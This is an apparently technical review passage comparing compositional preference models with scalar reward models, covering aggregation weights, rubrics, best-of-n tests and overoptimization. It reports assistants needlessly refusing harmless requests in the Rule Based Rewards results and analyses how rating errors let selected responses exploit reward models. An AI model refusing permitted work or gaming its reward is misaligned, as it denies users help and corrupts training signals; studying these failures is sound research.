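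These errors are hard to reconcile with the correlations in the same paper. On the synthetic conversations, predicted and actual satisfaction correlated at only about 0.40. If all the ratings are pooled, reducing the error from 0.82, which a constant guess would give, to 0.396 requires a correlation of at least 0.87. One possible explanation is that Hashemi and colleagues computed the correlations separately for each judge. Much of the improvement would then come from knowing how generous each judge is. That helps predict a rating but doesn't help choose between two responses, because a judge's generosity raises both scores equally. Hashemi and colleagues did not test how well their predictions choose between responses.

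The network also lacks the main advantage of a weighted sum, which is that a developer can look up how much a feature such as redundancy counts and dispute the weight. But it predicted redundancy better by drawing on the answers to all nine questions. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the annotators' ratings, compared with 0.03 for the language model's own ratings of redundancy.

A third kind of aggregator is a language model that reads all the criteria and returns one overall score. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried both this and a weighted sum when they trained a model on medical and scientific questions. The language model's overall score gave the best results, and they describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle.

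*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found the opposite result from Gunjal and colleagues. In the study, 87 participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with stored memories about the participant and one without. A language-model judge that received a list of criteria and weighed them itself agreed with the participants 59.6% of the time, while a logistic regression over twelve rubric features agreed 72.8% of the time. The papers probably disagree because Gunjal and colleagues set their weights by hand, while the regression learned its weights from other participants in the same study. This explanation is only a reasonable guess because the result rests on just 291 clear preferences.

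### Weights that depend on the prompt

The simplest way to let the weights vary is to fit several sets. Rule Based Rewards uses a different set of features and weights for each of its three response types. A person or a classifier must first decide which response type each prompt calls for.

The regression in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* lets the prompt affect the predicted preference without changing any weights. One of its features is how relevant the stored memories are to the question, which the rater judges without seeing either answer. Such a feature would normally cancel out because it has the same value for both answers, but here one of the two answers always used the memories, so the feature can count in that answer's favour. Its weight of 0.386 means participants leaned further towards the personalized answer when the memories were more relevant. Because one answer is always personalized,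 the regression can also use a constant term to measure how much people like personalized answers in general.

Wang and colleagues go much further. In ArmoRM, a second small network reads the prompt and produces 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to one. They trained this network on ten sets of preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss and left everything else frozen. A network of this sort could fix the problem with the chicken thermometer. Response B was two standard deviations ahead on detail and one ahead on readability, but two behind on factuality. If a question about food safety produced weights of 0.5 for factuality, 0.2 for detail and 0.1 for readability, B's lead would be

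(2 × 0.2) + (1 × 0.1) − (2 × 0.5) = −0.5,

and the correct answer would win.

With negative weights ruled out, no mixture of the 19 attribute scores could avoid favouring long responses, because most of the scores rose with verbosity. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other attribute scores, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score has no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This removes the correlation only on average over that dataset, so it may remain for particular kinds of prompt. The adjustment may also penalize a response that is long for a good reason.

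On RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs for testing reward models, ArmoRM scored 89.0 in 2024. The scalar model it was built on scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. Some of the gain may come from the extra training data rather than the attributes. Scalar models have since caught up. ArmoRM scored 76.8 on the benchmark's harder chat questions, while Sun and colleagues report 90.4 for Skywork-Reward-V2, a recent scalar model of the same size.

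Prompt-dependent weights also make the model harder to inspect, because a developer can no longer read through a single list of weights before training begins. The developer can see that factuality made up half of the score for a given prompt, but a neural network computed that weight, so the reason for it is hard to determine.

Sun and colleagues use a fixed bank of about a thousand criteria, each with one weight that applies to every prompt. A small network selects the criteria that matter for each prompt and sets how strongly each one applies, and the rater uses the top six. When they kept the selection but gave all six criteria equal weight, accuracy on RubricBench fell from 82.8% to 64.3%. That drop probably overstates the value of fitted weights, because the system had been trained to choose criteria that would be weighted unequally.

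Weights that a language model guesses seem to help much less. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, compared one fixed set of weights with weights that a judge model wrote for each task. The fixed set was 0.1 to 3.0 points better on safety, and the two were within a point of each other on usefulness.

### Fixed lists and prompt-specific rubrics

The systems described so far score responses on features that are reused across prompts. In much of the work on rubrics in 2025 and 2026, a language model instead writes new criteria for each prompt. For the question about chicken, a fixed list includes whether the answer is factually correct, while a prompt-specific rubric might include whether it gives 74 °C. The narrower criterion is easier to grade, and a friendly answer that leaves out the temperature is much less likely to satisfy it.

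Criteria written for a single prompt are hard to weight. A regression can estimate how much factuality counts when thousands of preference pairs have ratings for it. The criterion about 74 °C appears in only one rubric, so there is usually no data to fit its weight to, and the weight has to be chosen. Gunjal and colleagues have a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and label each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, then assign these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 by hand. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, the language-model call that writes a criterion also gives it a weight from 1 to 3. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise takes its weights from a criterion's type or directly from the rubric.

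Gunjal and colleagues also trained a model with a fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether the response is concise, and it did worse than the models trained with prompt-specific rubrics. They conclude that generic criteria miss what a given question requires. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test a compositional preference model, because they weighted all the generic criteria equally instead of learning the weights from data.

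An example from Sun and colleagues shows what a fixed list can miss. A user asked for help polishing a personal statement for graduate school. One response was a revised statement, and the other was four bullet points of advice on how to revise it. The criteria from the shared bank favored clear bullets and coherence, so the system picked the advice. A human-written rubric for that prompt required the response to return a revised text. Across the whole benchmark, though, the shared bank scored 82.8%, almost as high as human-written rubrics (83.1%) and far higher than rubrics that the same language model wrote for itself (59.0%). Sun and colleagues attribute the low score to criteria such as clarity and completeness, which describe good responses in general and fail to separate two decent ones.

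By late 2026, several groups were fitting weights over rubric scores. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses almost the same regression as Go and colleagues, over features that a language model proposed. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) fit linear weights over criteria they derived from Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

Two other systems fit weights for rubrics that change from task to task. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) uses the results of coding agents' repeated attempts at each task. It picks the weights whose ranking of the attempts agrees best with those results, even after it adds noise to the ratings. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the model that writes the rubrics. That model earns a reward when its rubric scores the preferred reply above the other one, and a further reward when its weights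 put the kinds of support in the preferred reply in the right order. The weights for a new conversation therefore draw on preferences about earlier ones. The drawback is that another neural network chooses the criteria and their weights.

Other groups look for better weights without fitting them to preferences. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) has a language model judge which criterion is more important in every pair from the rubric, then converts these judgments into weights. This improved accuracy over equal weights by up to 5.79%. But a rubric with 20 criteria needs 190 comparisons, and in a field like medicine the model may not know which criterion is more important. *MetaRubric* (2026) shifts the weights during training towards the kinds of criteria that the assistant keeps failing. This focuses training on the assistant's weaknesses, but it doesn't measure what anyone prefers.

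Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat the criteria like exam questions. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, describes a question by its difficulty and by how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. A response's score is an estimate of its quality based on which criteria it meets, so two responses that meet the same number can get different scores. But a criterion can separate responses very well without being important. The method also assumes that every criterion measures the same underlying quality, which is doubtful when accuracy and brevity conflict.

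### Replacing the scalar model or adding to it

Mu and colleagues kept a scalar reward model because explicit rules work for refusals but not for everything. It is easy to say that a refusal should contain a short apology, but much harder to write down what makes a good essay. They therefore used a scalar model trained only on helpfulness comparisons to score a reply's general quality, and used the rules for safety. The scalar model alone gave similar scores to ideal refusals, clumsy refusals and replies with forbidden content. Adding the rules separated the three groups in the right order.

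The team then used reinforcement learning to train three large assistants. The reward came from the helpfulness model alone for the first, from a reward model also trained on human safety labels for the second, and from the helpfulness model plus the rules for the third. Researchers on the team judged the replies without knowing which assistant wrote them. They labeled 283 of the prompts as deserving an answer and 70 as deserving a hard refusal.

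| Reward | Replies without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, 2ab / (a + b), which is low if either is low. It measures how the finished assistant balances safety against needless refusal. It does not measure how well the reward predicts people's preferences or how good the answers are.

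F1 also treats the two kinds of failure as equally bad. Compared with human labels, the rules scored 2.7 points lower on safety and 12.3 points higher on harmless requests. A developer who considers unsafe replies much worse than needless refusals could reasonably choose the human labels. The rules' F1 is only 1.3 points above the helpfulness-only model's, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so the difference could be chance. The result is clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real users, where Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, rated 85.7% of replies safe with helpfulness-only training, 95.2% with the rules and 98.8% with human labels.

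The human-label assistant was so cautious partly because of how its data was produced. Its first version refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the harmless prompts in its data had included a refusal as an example of a bad reply, so the reward model had hardly learned that refusing could be wrong, and the team had to add such examples by hand. A rule against needless refusals doesn't depend on the mix of examples. When the team added the rules to the cautious reward model, the share of harmless requests that a medium-sized assistant answered rose from 75.3% to 91.7%.

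On safety-related prompts, dropping the scalar score and relying on the rules alone lowered the share only slightly, from 93.7% to 91.3%, but this was a narrow setting with a detailed policy. As a general replacement for the scalar score, Sun and colleagues' method has had mixed results. It scored 82.8% on RubricBench against 61.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2, but averaged 87.2% against 90.3% on three general benchmarks. It was weak on safety, scoring 72.4% against 96.7% on one of those three.

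Adding rules to a scalar model brings back the opacity that compositional preference models are meant to remove. A developer can read the weights on the rules, but they explain only part of the total score, which still includes whatever the scalar model rewards by accident. The rules may also have too little effect under strong optimization. Every feature in Rule Based Rewards is a probability, so the rules can add or subtract only a limited amount, but the formula does not limit the scalar score. If training produces replies that the scalar model scores far above anything in the synthetic rankings, the fitted weights may be too small for the rules to offset those scores.

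## Does it pick better responses and predict human choices?

A good preference model should pick the best response from a batch and correctly predict which of two responses a person preferred. A model can get better at one of these while getting worse at the other. Go and colleagues tested only how well their models pick the best response.

### Picking the best of sixteen

In their test, Flan-T5-Large, a language model with 780 million parameters, wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The response that the preference model scored highest was then compared with a random one from the same 16. Claude 2 graded both from 1 to 10, and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which the selected response got the higher grade. Language-model judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first, so the researchers had Claude 2 grade each pair in both orders and averaged the grades. A preference model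 that scored responses at random would win half the time, while one that agreed exactly with Claude 2's grades would win almost always.

The prompts came from HH-RLHF and SHP, two datasets of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose between machine-written replies. In SHP, according to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), people wrote the replies, and the label shows which one Reddit users preferred.

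| Preference model | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 as rater | 81.0% (one trial) | 67.2% (one trial) |
| Compositional, Flan-T5-XL as rater | 74.2% (± 3.4) | 58.0% (± 4.5) |
| Scalar, Flan-T5-XL | 58.8% (± 3.0) | 56.4% (± 3.7) |
| Scalar, trained on more data | 82.9% (± 5.0) | 61.9% (± 6.0) |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, in percentage points, from ten trials.

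The two middle rows give the fairest comparison between the compositional and scalar models, because both use the same three-billion-parameter network and the same preference pairs. On HH-RLHF the compositional model leads by 15.4 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of that lead is about 4.5 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. On SHP the lead is only 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 5.8, so only the HH-RLHF result is evidence that the compositional design picks better responses than a scalar model of the same size.

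GPT-3.5 did better than Flan-T5-XL as a rater on both datasets, with leads of 6.8 and 9.2 points, but Go and colleagues ran only one trial with it. If this experiment used 100 prompts, as their other best-of-n experiments did, the standard error of a single trial would be four or five points. The leads suggest that a stronger rater helps, but neither is conclusive.

No human judged these responses, which Go and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They chose Claude 2 as the judge because it had not supplied any of the feature ratings, so it could not simply favour responses picked using its own ratings. But they told Claude 2 to rate the "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details" of each response, and all four qualities are also on the compositional model's feature list. Helpfulness, detail and factuality have the three largest weights when GPT-3.5 is the rater. The compositional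 model therefore scores responses on much the same qualities as the judge, while the scalar model has to learn from crowdworkers' choices which qualities matter. Some of the 15-point lead may come from this overlap.

### How much comes from splitting up the judgment?

One of the paper's reviewers noticed that a much simpler method, picking the response that Flan-T5-XL rates most helpful, also beats the scalar model. Go and colleagues tested this as a compositional model with a single feature, then added the other features roughly in order of weight.

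| Number of features | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (helpfulness) | 70.7% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 71.5% | 2.4 |
| 6 | 75.4% | 3.8 |
| 10 | 73.5% | 3.7 |
| 14 | 74.2% | 3.4 |

Helpfulness alone accounts for 11.9 points of the 15.4-point gap between the scalar model and the full compositional model. The other thirteen features add 3.5 points, which is less than the standard error of the difference. Go and colleagues conclude that decomposition can bring an additional benefit, but the table is also compatible with no additional benefit.

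With a single feature, the fitted weight doesn't affect which response wins, because any positive weight puts the responses in the same order. The one-feature version therefore learned nothing from the preference pairs, yet it beat a scalar model of the same size fine-tuned on 10,000 of them. Go and colleagues suggest that they had too little preference data for the scalar model to do well, whereas a prompted language model can draw on what it learned from its much larger general training set.

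Even the last 3.5 points may not come from better judgment. Flan-T5-XL rates helpfulness in whole numbers from 1 to 10, so several of the 16 responses may tie for first place, and the choice among them is then arbitrary. Extra features break such ties, and they might raise the win rate for that reason alone. Go and colleagues did not test this by replacing the whole-number rating with an average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, which would rarely produce a tie.

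A single helpfulness rating would, however, be as opaque as the output of a scalar model.

The bottom row of the first table supports the idea that the scalar model was short of data. It shows two existing scalar models built on a network called DeBERTa, one trained on a large collection that included HH-RLHF and the other on a large collection that included SHP. On HH-RLHF, the first model has the highest win rate, though its lead over the GPT-3.5 version is well within the margin of error. On SHP, the other model ranks just below the GPT-3.5 version. Both differ from the Flan-T5-XL scalar model in architecture as well as training data, so the extra data may not explain the whole improvement. But they do show that the scalar design did not limit the Flan-T5-XL model to 58.8%.

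### Predicting what people chose

A win rate is based on another language model's judgments of the selected responses, so it doesn't directly test whether a preference model has learned what people like. The direct test is to hide some of the human labels and count how many the model predicts correctly. Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Dataset Featurization*, using the fourteen features of Go and colleagues with the newer GPT-4 as the rater. They also tested whether a program could find equally good features without an expert to write them.

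Their program starts from 1,000 preferred responses in each dataset. GPT-4o compares each response with five others and proposes five features that set it apart, such as "uses a first-person perspective". This gives about 5,000 candidate features, many of them near-duplicates. The program groups them by meaning into 1,000 clusters and keeps one feature from each. GPT-4o then marks which responses have which features, and the program discards any feature found in fewer than 5% of the responses.

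The program chooses among the remaining features by measuring how much each one helps a language model, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, predict the original responses. For example, if the prompt says that a response is divided into clear sections, the model should predict the actual text better. This would lower its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the text. The program adds the feature that lowers average perplexity most, then repeats the step with the features it has already chosen, until it has 50.

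This search barely uses human preferences. The program uses only preferred responses and never compares them with the rejected ones, so the features describe how responses vary, whether or not people care about the variation. The regression later estimates which features people like. Before fitting it, Bravansky and colleagues had GPT-4 rate both responses in each pair from 1 to 10 on every feature, and they dropped features whose ratings hardly varied. Their prompt asked for five ratings at once, which makes the halo effect more likely than with the separate prompts Go and colleagues used.

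In the table below, accuracy is the share of held-out human choices that the model predicted correctly. For the win rates, GPT-4 Turbo compared the selected response with a random one.

| Features | HH-RLHF accuracy | HH-RLHF win rate | SHP accuracy | SHP win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hand-written | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| 5 automatic | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| 14 automatic | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
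| 50 automatic | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

On HH-RLHF, it took 50 automatic features to come within a point of the hand-written list. On SHP, 14 automatic features matched the hand-written list and 50 beat it by two points. Experts can evidently write a good list for conversations with an assistant, but their advantage is small and disappears on Reddit posts, where it is harder to guess what readers will like.

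Guessing gets 50% on these pairs, and people disagree about them so much that no model comes close to 100%, so an accuracy of 68.9% is better than it may seem. Sharma and colleagues, whose regression reached 71.3% on HH-RLHF, found that no single feature changed the probability of a response being preferred by more than about six percentage points. The regression got its accuracy by adding up many small effects, as the aggregator does in a compositional preference model.

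The win rates for the hand-written features partly confirm the original result. On HH-RLHF, the 81% win rate matches what Go and colleagues found in their single trial with GPT-3.5, although both the rater and the judge had changed. On SHP, the win rate was only 56.2%, compared with 67.2% in the original trial. GPT-4 is a better rater than GPT-3.5, so the win rate should have risen. Either the original SHP result was high by chance, or GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 judge answers to Reddit posts differently.

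Bravansky and colleagues also checked whether models trained on separate parts of the data give similar scores to the responses that one of them selects. On HH-RLHF, models with automatic features and models with hand-written features were about equally consistent. On SHP, models with automatic features were clearly more consistent, and the one with five features was the most consistent. The researchers think that SHP labels are noisy and that a model with more features can fit the noise more easily.

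### Why better predictions did not bring better picks

On SHP, going from 14 automatic features to 50 raised accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered the win rate by 13.5 points. On HH-RLHF, going from 5 features to 50 also raised accuracy, by 4.5 points, and lowered the win rate, by 3 points. Bravansky and colleagues note that extra features brought no clear improvement in win rate, but they don't explain why.

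The most likely reason is that the two measures depend on different judges. Accuracy on SHP measures agreement with Reddit users, while the win rate measures agreement with GPT-4 Turbo. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven preference datasets and found that Reddit users like slang, jokes and personal anecdotes. After controlling for length, a reply that offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance was 10 percentage points more likely to win on Reddit. Crowdworkers in HH-RLHF, by contrast, disliked flippant jokes.

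On SHP, the 50-feature model of Bravansky and colleagues learned the preferences of Reddit users. Its largest weight, 0.217, is for conveying surprise, and a "playful and whimsical tone" has a weight of 0.159. A model like this predicts Reddit votes well, but it will also pick the most whimsical of a batch of answers, and GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, may not rate that answer highly. If this explanation is right, the win rate fell because the model more faithfully represented people whose preferences differ from the judge's, not because it got worse at its task.

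The texts differ too, because the regression learned from Reddit replies written by people and then chose among responses from a small language model. Best-of-n sampling also uses only the highest-scoring response, so a model can be right about most ordinary pairs and still be wrong about the extreme cases it selects.

Chance may account for some of the drop. Bravansky and colleagues give no margins of error for their win rates. With 100 prompts, a difference of 13.5 points would be about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not overwhelming.

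Predictive accuracy and response quality can also improve together. The criterion weights in *Not All Criteria Matter* predicted preferences modestly better than equal weights did, and they also helped to train a better assistant. Training with them improved a small model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a standard test judged by a language model, by 40.87% over the untrained version, compared with 14.12% with equal weights.

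### How does it compare with current scalar models?

Bravansky and colleagues did not include a scalar reward model in their accuracy and win-rate comparison, and the scalar models that Go and colleagues tested are now old. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) notes that newer scalar models remain the usual choice, and *CAMEL* (2026) describes them as efficient and stable.

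Some researchers trust scalar reward models enough to use them as judges. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tests new reward models by having them pick the best of eight responses to HH-RLHF prompts. Two existing scalar models, Skywork-Reward-V2 and the much larger INF-ORM, then grade the picks. Go and colleagues used Claude 2 as the judge instead.

No published test appears to compare a compositional preference model that uses a current rater with a current scalar model on HH-RLHF or SHP. Similar work has used newer raters. *PReMISE* (2026), for example, fits almost the same regression to ratings from DeepSeek-V3 to measure how well the scores on a set of rubrics predict human choices.

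The nearest comparison on the same data comes from Movva and colleagues, who tested a scalar model fine-tuned from the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 against a logistic regression on 32 human-readable features. They report AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

| Dataset | Scalar model | Regression on full embeddings | Regression on 32 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 |
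| Reddit (SHP) | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 |
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 |

The features nearly match the scalar model on LMArena, a public site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, but on HH-RLHF they capture only 30% of the scalar model's improvement over guessing.

This result is evidence against small interpretable models in general, but it doesn't directly test a compositional preference model, because no language model rated the responses. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe embeddings (lists of numbers that summarize the meaning of a text) with a few active features. A language model only named the features afterwards.

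Most of the loss on HH-RLHF occurs before the features are used. A regression on the full embeddings, with 1,536 numbers for each response, reaches only 0.647. Movva and colleagues note that embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, so they removed questions with objectively correct answers. A prompted rater can try to judge correctness, so the gap between 0.789 and 0.587 probably overstates what a compositional preference model would lose.

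A rough conversion supports this. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.789 corresponds to an accuracy of about 71.5% on preference pairs, close to the 71.3% of Sharma and colleagues and not far above the 68.9% that Bravansky and colleagues got with the hand-written features. On Reddit, the scalar model's 0.833 corresponds to about 75%, well above the 67.9% for 50 automatic features. But Movva and colleagues kept only the Reddit pairs in which the winner had at least twice as many upvotes as the loser, which makes them easier to predict. The three groups also used different samples of HH-RLHF, so these figures are only weak evidence that a compositional model with a good rater comes within a few points of a scalar model on that dataset.

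*JudgeProfile* (2026), which uses a logistic model to combine language models' judgments of separate attributes, points to a similar deficit. Fine-tuning on the full data did better than changing the weights for three of the four judges it studied. The paper suggests that one set of weights can't capture priorities that change from question to question. Sun and colleagues' findings only partly support this explanation, because their system adapts its criteria to the prompt and still had mixed results.

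A list of features may also be incomplete. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model propose the main dimensions on which people might choose between options. Ten or fifteen dimensions accounted for 14% to 17% of the variation among moral dilemmas, films and wines, as measured in text embeddings. Fifteen dimensions accounted for only 6% of the variation among language-model responses, which evidently differ in many more ways than a short list can cover.

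However, much of that variation may have nothing to do with preference. A response about Peru and one about tax law have very different embeddings, but nobody prefers one to the other for that reason. In two experiments with about 450 people each, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that steering a preference model towards the named dimensions made it better at predicting people's later choices about dilemmas and films. Ignoring most of the differences helped because it stopped the model from giving weight to irrelevant ones. They did not repeat the experiments with chatbot responses.

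*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, argues that scalar rewards are "structurally inadequate" for training modern language models. It cites a proof that any finite, fixed set of criteria fails to capture some possible true reward. That proof applies at least as much to a list of fourteen features as to a scalar model, and it doesn't show how much a particular list misses in practice, which only tests on real preferences can measure.

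Attribute scores and overall comparisons may each contain information that the other lacks. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains one network to give each response a single score, learned from preference pairs, and separate scores for several attributes. Training on the attributes made the single score harder to exploit on unfamiliar prompts, and training on the pairs made the attribute scores more accurate. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on both outperformed a baseline ten times its size.

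## Is it harder to exploit than a scalar reward model?

Choosing the best of sixteen responses is a weak test of whether a preference model can be exploited. Suppose a model badly overrates one response in a hundred. A pool of sixteen has an 85% chance of containing none of these, so the flaw seldom matters. A pool of 256 will contain two or three on average, and the model will tend to pick one of them. A model can therefore do well at n = 16 and fail when a developer chooses from a larger pool.

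Go and colleagues expected compositional models to be more robust than scalar ones under heavier selection, and tested this in three experiments. Flan-T5-Large wrote up to 256 responses to each of 100 held-out prompts, and the researchers tracked the scores of the selected responses as the number of responses per prompt, n, grew. To compare models, they rescaled each model's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training data.

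### Three best-of-n experiments

One experiment tested whether two models of the same kind agree when each is fitted on a different set of 10,000 preference pairs. Model A picked the best of n responses, and then models A and B both scored the pick. A's score will be high because A chose the response that it scored highest. B learned from different human choices, so if its score is much lower, part of A's score came from quirks of A's sample. The gap between the two scalar models widened as n grew. The gap between the compositional models stayed much smaller, and with Flan-T5-XL as the rater this held up to n = 256. Bravansky and colleagues later used this test to compare lists of features.

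Another experiment compares each model with an outside reference, one of the two DeBERTa scalar models that other developers had trained on larger datasets. This time the reference model picked the responses. As n grew, every model's scores rose along with the reference model's, and the compositional models' scores stayed closer to the reference scores than the scalar model's did.

The remaining experiment follows the gold-and-proxy test that Gao and colleagues introduced. The DeBERTa models, acting as gold models, labeled preference pairs. Go and colleagues fitted compositional and scalar proxies to those labels, then used each proxy to pick the best of n responses. The proxy score diverged from the gold score in every case, but for the compositional proxies the gap was smaller and appeared at larger n. The table gives the rank correlation between average proxy scores and average gold scores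 across the values of n.

| Proxy model | HH-RLHF | SHP | Largest n tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 as rater | 0.997 | 0.981 | 16 |
| Compositional, Flan-T5-XL as rater | 0.926 | 0.928 | 256 |
| Scalar, Flan-T5-XL | 0.665 | 0.057 | 256 |

### How strong is this evidence?

Agreement between models A and B shows that the fit has low variance, meaning it depends little on which pairs were sampled, but not that the fit is right. For example, suppose a preference model's only feature is length. If two versions are fitted on any two large samples in which people tend to prefer longer responses, their rescaled scores will agree almost perfectly at every n, and both will rank the longest of 256 answers as the best.

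Sunkavalli found a similar difference between stability and accuracy in language models that grade essays. Averaging two scores from the same model was enough to make its grades highly reproducible, but a second trained human was still more accurate on three of four sets of English essays.

The compositional models also had a built-in reason to agree, because A and B use the same rater. A response gets the same raw ratings in both, so, apart from small differences in standardization, the two scores can differ only through the weights:

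S_A(y) − S_B(y) = Σ (λ_c in A − λ_c in B) × r_c(y).

If Flan-T5-XL gives a false answer 10 for factuality, both compositional models raise the answer's score by nearly the same amount, so the mistake nearly cancels out of the gap between them. The gap can therefore reveal almost none of the rater's mistakes. The scalar models had no fixed component like the rater, because fine-tuning adjusted each network separately on its own sample. Their gap can reveal a mistake anywhere in either network, provided that the two samples led to different mistakes.

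The comparison with the DeBERTa model avoids this problem, because DeBERTa doesn't depend on the rater. But DeBERTa also selected the responses, and the compositional models only scored them. Nobody searched for responses that the compositional models overrate. Go and colleagues accurately describe the experiment as a test of generalization, but it doesn't test exploitation.

The rank correlations in the gold-and-proxy experiment are easy to misread. For each pool size n, Go and colleagues averaged the proxy scores and the gold scores of the selected responses, then computed the correlation between the two lists of averages. A larger pool gives the proxy more to choose from, so the average proxy score rises with n almost by definition. The correlation therefore measures how steadily the average gold score rises with n, not how far it rises or how well the proxy ranks the responses to any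 one prompt.

A proxy can have a higher rank correlation than another and still find worse responses. Suppose one proxy gives gold scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 at n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The scores never fall, so the rank correlation is 1. Another proxy gives 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.95. It finds much better responses, but the small dip at the end lowers its correlation to 0.9. The scalar model's correlation on SHP is far lower, at 0.057. Increasing n brought no steady improvement there, which is what one would expect if the gold score rose for a while and then fell back.

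The near-perfect figures for GPT-3.5 come from a gentler test. Go and colleagues stopped at n = 16 with this rater because of the cost of computing. Best-of-n sampling shifts the responses away from the writer's ordinary output by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of

log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, the formula gives about 1.8 nats at n = 16 and 4.5 at n = 256. The distance d in the curve of Gao and colleagues is the square root of this value, so the test of the GPT-3.5 version reached only d = 1.35, while the tests of the other two reached 2.13. A test that ended at n = 16 would give a perfect correlation even for a proxy whose gold score peaked later, at n = 34, where d is 1.6.

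That leaves the two proxies built on Flan-T5-XL, which were tested over the same range of n. The compositional one has a large lead on both datasets, and this is the best direct evidence that the design resists overoptimization. However, the scalar model was a weak baseline. Go and colleagues suspect that they had too little data to make it robust, and the constants in the curve of Gao and colleagues depend on the amount of data. The model that generated the responses, Flan-T5-Large, was also weak. Many of its published responses are only a word or two long, so it is unlikely to produce the kind of answer that misleads a rater.

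### A small formula with a large rater

The method's inventors have argued that a model with only 13 fitted parameters, or 14 with length included, is very hard to exploit. Go and colleagues also attribute the agreement between models A and B to the small number of coefficients, and they expect features that people chose for their meaning to allow less reward hacking.

This argument is sound for overfitting, because the aggregator has no weight for a coincidental pattern that isn't on its list of features. But an assistant can exploit any difference between the score and what people want, whether or not overfitting caused it, and the language model that rates the features makes mistakes even without being fitted to preference data.

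To see where the mistakes go, write each rating as the value that an ideal rater would give plus an error e_c(y). The score then splits into two sums:

S(y) = Σ λ_c × (ideal rating on c) + Σ λ_c × e_c(y).

The aggregator's small size doesn't reduce the rater's errors. Each error enters the score multiplied by the weight of its feature.

Such errors are common. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had language models rate the same response ten times. At least one rating in five differed from the model's most frequent answer, and the ratings clustered so tightly near the top of the scale that small inconsistencies had large effects. Using only the rater's most likely answer, as Go and colleagues did, removes the variation between runs, but that answer can still be wrong.

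Selection turns these errors into apparent gains. In a simple invented case, the total score is true quality plus rating error. The two are independent and both follow bell curves, with standard deviations q and e. When a response is selected for its high score, part of its lead over the average response is expected to be quality and the rest error. For bell curves, the share that is error is

e² / (q² + e²).

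The share of the gain that comes from error doesn't depend on n, because a larger pool only raises the winning score. If the errors' standard deviation is half that of quality, the share is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. In standard deviations of quality, the best of 16 responses then scores 1.97 above average, with 1.58 from quality and 0.39 from error. The best of 256 scores 3.16 above average, with 2.53 from quality and 0.63 from error. If the errors are as spread out as quality, they make up half of the gain.

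Quality keeps rising in this example, so the average gold score would too, and the rank correlation would be 1 even though half of the apparent gain comes from rating errors. A rank correlation such as 0.997 is therefore good evidence that the gold score didn't peak within the range tested, but much of the improvement in the proxy score could still come from rating errors.

True quality falls only if the errors have heavier tails than a bell curve, for example if a few bad responses get enormous scores. The compositional design helps prevent this because ratings stop at 10, whereas a scalar network's output has no such limit. With the GPT-3.5 weights, a completely false answer that the rater judges completely true gains nine raw points of factuality, which add just under 0.5 to its score. Length is the compositional model's only feature without a limit, and each extra standard deviation adds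 0.101 to the score.

Using many ratings could also help if their errors were independent and partly cancelled out. Suppose the error in each of the thirteen ratings has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the true part of the total score has a standard deviation of 0.8. With the GPT-3.5 weights, independent errors produce an error of 0.23 in the total and account for 8% of the gain in score from selecting high-scoring responses. If one overall impression shifts all thirteen ratings together, the error in the total is 0.59 and accounts for 35% of the gain.

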